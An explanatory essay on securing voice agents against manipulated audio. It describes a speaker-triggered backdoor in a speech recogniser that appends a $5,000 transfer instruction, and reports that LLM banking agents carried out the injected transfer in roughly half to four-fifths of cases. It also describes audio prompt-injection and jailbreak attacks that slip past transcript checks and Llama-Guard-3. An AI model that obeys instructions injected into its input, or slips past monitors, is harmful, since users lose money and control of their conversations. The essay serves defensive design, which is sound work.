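Companies can also reduce the number of texts that are useful to an attacker. If a bank asks for confirmation in its app before paying anyone new, no transcript is enough by itself to trigger the payment. If 0.2% of clean transcripts contain such a request, the bank has to ask an extra question for 0.2% of clean utterances, but it doesn't have to guess which requests come from attacks. This works for actions that the bank can delay until the customer confirms them. It helps much less with transcripts of court hearings or medical consultations, where almost any sentence that nobody said could do harm.

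## Voice agents and attacks that leave the transcript plausible

A false transcript does the quickest damage when a program acts on it. Voice agents are programs that hold a spoken conversation and use tools, for example to book an appointment, send an email or make a payment. A transcript check can stop a wrong action only if the agent bases its decision on the text being checked, and not every agent does.

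### Two ways to build a voice agent

In a chained agent, a recogniser turns speech into text, a language model uses the text to determine what to do, and a speech synthesiser reads out the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* suggests this design for services that need to inspect the text between stages, such as for policy checks before the language model responds. A transcript-only detector can run between the recogniser and the language model, so the program can stop before a flagged transcript reaches the language model.

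In a direct-audio agent, one model takes in the sound, chooses the action and speaks the reply. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* lists shorter delays and access to tone of voice as advantages. Developers can still get a transcript of the user's speech, but a separate recogniser produces it. OpenAI tells them to treat it as "a rough guide", and it may arrive after the model has responded.

A voice agent's transcript can differ greatly from what the model responds to. In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's forum, a developer said "My wifi doesn't work" and the transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model correctly answered the complaint about the wifi. An attack could do the opposite, manipulating the response while the transcript looks normal.

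OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) offers a partial remedy by asking the voice model itself for a transcript in a second request. This transcript should be closer to the model's own interpretation. But the model runs again with different instructions, so an attack might affect its response without affecting the transcript.

Some agents mix the designs. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, a voice model handles the conversation and passes tasks to a separate backend. In one mode, the handoff message doesn't describe the task, and OpenAI tells developers to work out the request from the transcript and their own records. A transcript check can then stop the action, even though the model that talks to the user works from audio.

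Direct-audio models can also behave much like chained ones. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several with chains that feed Whisper's transcript to the same language model. When the direct-audio model Ultravox and its matching chain both misjudged the topic of a news item, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio matched its chain less closely, with an agreement of 0.54 on a sentiment test, compared with 0.75 for Ultravox. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

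Billa also found that representations of the utterance's words emerge inside the models. But Billa did not test attacks, and a separate transcript may still be unreliable under one. A perturbation could lead Ultravox to represent one sentence internally while another recogniser transcribes a different one.

### A recogniser that misreports one person

Chained agents have a different weakness in that someone may have tampered with the recogniser. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker with access to a model's training can plant in it. The recogniser transcribes most people normally, but one person's ordinary speech triggers a false transcript. Nobody alters the recording, so the audio contains no perturbation to find.

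The main tests used a medium-sized version of Whisper and recordings of the actor Judi Dench. In the simplest test, the recogniser replaced the whole transcript with "I am hacked" for 90.2% of her recordings and 1.7% of other people's.

Another version was designed to add or remove a negation, and it succeeded on 35.0% of the recordings where the grammar allowed this. The untampered recogniser scored 3.4% by the same measure, presumably because of ordinary errors. This backdoor also made the recogniser less accurate for everyone, raising the word error rate on one standard test set from 6.7% to 19.7%. A company that regularly tests its recogniser might therefore notice the problem without an attack detector.

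The most dangerous version added an instruction at the end of the transcript to transfer $5,000. According to the paper's summary, this happened in 96.9% of the target speaker's transcripts. The average over three training runs was 93.2% for Whisper and 77.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small audio model used as a recogniser.

Krčo and colleagues then passed the transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated bank. Of the Whisper transcripts that contained the instruction, Claude Haiku carried out the transfer in 47.9%, GPT-4o in 57.3%, Claude Sonnet in 70.8% and Claude Opus in 82.3%. The summary's figure of "up to 87.5%" is higher than any of these averages. These percentages exclude recordings where the recogniser failed to add the instruction. With those included, roughly 45% to 77% of the target's utterances would have led to a transfer, depending on the agent. GPT-4o's results varied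 widely between training runs, and newer agents may respond differently.

Krčo and colleagues note that inspecting the transcript can't reveal the trigger, because the trigger is a voice. But a detector doesn't need to find the trigger if the false text looks wrong. They did not test a transcript detector, so the answers in this table come from reasoning, not measurement.

| False text | Odd in itself? | Odd in context? | Different from what the speaker said? |
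|---|---|---|---|
| "I am hacked" in place of the transcript | No | Usually | Yes, completely |
| An added or removed "not" | Seldom | Sometimes | Yes, by a word or two |
| A payment instruction at the end | Perhaps, where the two parts meet | Usually, but less so on a call to a bank | Yes, by a whole instruction |

An added negation is the hardest change to catch because the sentence stays grammatical. If a customer has just asked for an appointment and the next transcript reads "i do not want to come on tuesday", the contradiction can suggest an attack, but the customer may have changed their mind. A service with a second, untampered recogniser would do better to check whether the two transcripts differ in negation than to set a threshold on the word error rate between them.

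The payment instruction is much easier to notice, because a sudden request for a bank transfer is out of place in a conversation about films. Even on banking calls, it would be strange for nearly every utterance by one customer to end with the same request. An attacker could avoid that pattern by making the backdoor act less often, since a single transfer may be enough.

WaveGuard alters the recording and transcribes it again with the same recogniser. This would probably not help much against this backdoor, because it is triggered by a voice, which survives small changes to the recording. The "I am hacked" version still worked on 81.4% of recordings with added noise and 83.5% with echo.

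Further training on clean speech was the most effective defence for Whisper. In tests with two target speakers, it left the backdoor active on at most 2.3% of their recordings. It was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where training on one of three clean datasets reduced the attack's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also worked, but not when the attacker had included disguised speech in the training.

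### Text checks on direct-audio agents

With a direct-audio agent, the user's request may be normal while the manipulation affects only the response. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, called AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording before a user asks a model to do something with it, such as transcribe a meeting. The attacker can't see or change the user's instruction. Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

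These attacks leave no sign in the user's instruction, so Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a consistency check that also reads the response. They gave the model the instruction and its own response, and asked whether the response reflected an injected command instead of what the user wanted. The check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal responses. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the check would raise more than 1,400 false alarms for every attack it caught.

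The results also depended heavily on what the attack made the model do. The check did better on openly malicious responses, but it missed almost all responses in which the model refused to help or denied hearing anything. "The audio is empty" is a sensible answer to a request for a transcript if the recording really is empty, and the text alone doesn't show whether it is.

The check also relied on the model that the attack had just fooled. A separate, stronger language model might detect more of the malicious responses, but it would have the same difficulty with the claim about empty audio.

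Detectors that used the model's internals did better. One measured the model's attention to the recording compared with the user's instruction. 98% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 93% of attacks. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, these figures fell to 90% and 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. An adapted version of WaveGuard had AUCs below 0.6, far worse than in the original tests on recognisers, but the results aren't directly comparable because the adapted version had to compare the model's output scores instead of two transcripts.

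Content classifiers instead judge whether a request or response is harmful. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama-Guard-3, a language model trained for this task, on the inputs and responses of attacked audio models. When the attacker controlled the whole request and wanted dangerous information, the classifier caught 94% to 100% of successful attacks. It also flagged 50% to 100% of the cases counted as safe. Those cases seem to have been failed attacks, including responses that only repeated the harmful request, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users would get false alarms.

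Llama-Guard-3 flagged none of the attacks in which a third party interfered with somebody else's request. These attacks made the model reply to harmless questions with a rude refusal that contained one swear word. A classifier trained to find dangerous content could reasonably pass that reply, even though the user had lost control of the conversation.

The same paper shows that an attack on a direct-audio model may not show up in a separate transcript. Chen, Song and colleagues transcribed the attack audio with Whisper and scored the text for harmfulness from 0 to 1. When attackers did not hide their intent, scores were above 0.7 for those who controlled the whole request and above 0.3 for third parties. When they hid it, scores fell close to 0, but many of the attacks still worked. A harm filter that reads such a transcript would be unlikely to stop them.

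### Judging the audio and judging the request

Llama-Guard-3's failure against third parties is partly a matter of asking the wrong question. "Was this audio manipulated?" concerns the cause of a text. "Is this request harmful or unusual here?" concerns what will happen if the agent obeys it. The answers can differ, as these imagined cases show:

| Event | Manipulated audio? | Harmful or unusual request? |
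|---|---|---|
| A resident comes home and says "unlock the door" | No | No |
| A burglar shouts "unlock the door" through a window | No | Yes |
| An attack produces "unlock the door" while everyone is away | Yes | Yes |
| An attack changes "she" to "he" in a dictated shopping reminder | Yes | No |

Even a perfect manipulation detector would not stop a burglar who speaks the unlock command himself, because that audio has not been manipulated. Keeping the door locked to voice commands when nobody is home would stop both the burglar and an adversarial attack, without having to tell them apart.

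Developers can set and test such rules without any examples of attacks. The rules also work for both designs, because even a direct-audio agent usually has to produce a structured command to use a tool. For example, the program that carries out a payment command can compare its amount and recipient with fixed limits, regardless of any transcript. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends running a small model on the transcript during the conversation and blocking sensitive actions until its check passes, including when the check fails or takes too long. Because a separate transcript can be misleading, the program should check the command as well.

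#### Confirmation

Confirmation works only if the attacker can't also supply the answer. Suppose the agent asks a victim of the payment backdoor, "Do you want to transfer $5,000?" The victim says no, but the recogniser may add the transfer instruction to that answer too. Confirming with a button in an app avoids the compromised recogniser. The app should also show the amount and recipient from the actual payment command, because a manipulated model could misdescribe the payment.

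A model's habit of asking for confirmation isn't enough protection. In the AudioHijack tests, Voxtral-Mini often asked for confirmation before sending an email, which helped, but an attack that made it email the user's calendar entries still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% for two other models. In its GPT-Live guide, OpenAI makes the developer's program responsible for enforcing permissions and confirmations.

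In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested enforced confirmation on text-based agents. On banking tasks, confirmation combined with strict limits on tool commands reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%. The agent completed 79.7% of legitimate tasks, though some failures may have been unrelated to the defence. In a separate test with 50 scenarios, the same combination stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. Stricter instructions and a keyword filter also stopped every attack but blocked every legitimate action. Neither test shows how well people confirm spoken requests, especially if they get used to pressing "yes".

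#### Permission limits

Limits on what an agent may do don't depend on anyone noticing an attack. An assistant that only summarises meetings doesn't need permission to send emails, and without that permission, a manipulated recording can't make it send any. A banking agent could have a daily transfer limit and a list of approved recipients. The $5,000 transfer would then fail if it exceeded the limit or went to an unapproved account, but a smaller payment to an approved recipient could still go through.

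Asking for confirmation and limiting an agent's permissions don't help when the harm comes from the words themselves. An agent needs no special permission to tell a user that a recording is empty or to read out a link to a fraudulent website. For medical records, a clinician could check important statements with the patient before saving them, and the clinic could keep the audio long enough to check any that are questioned later.
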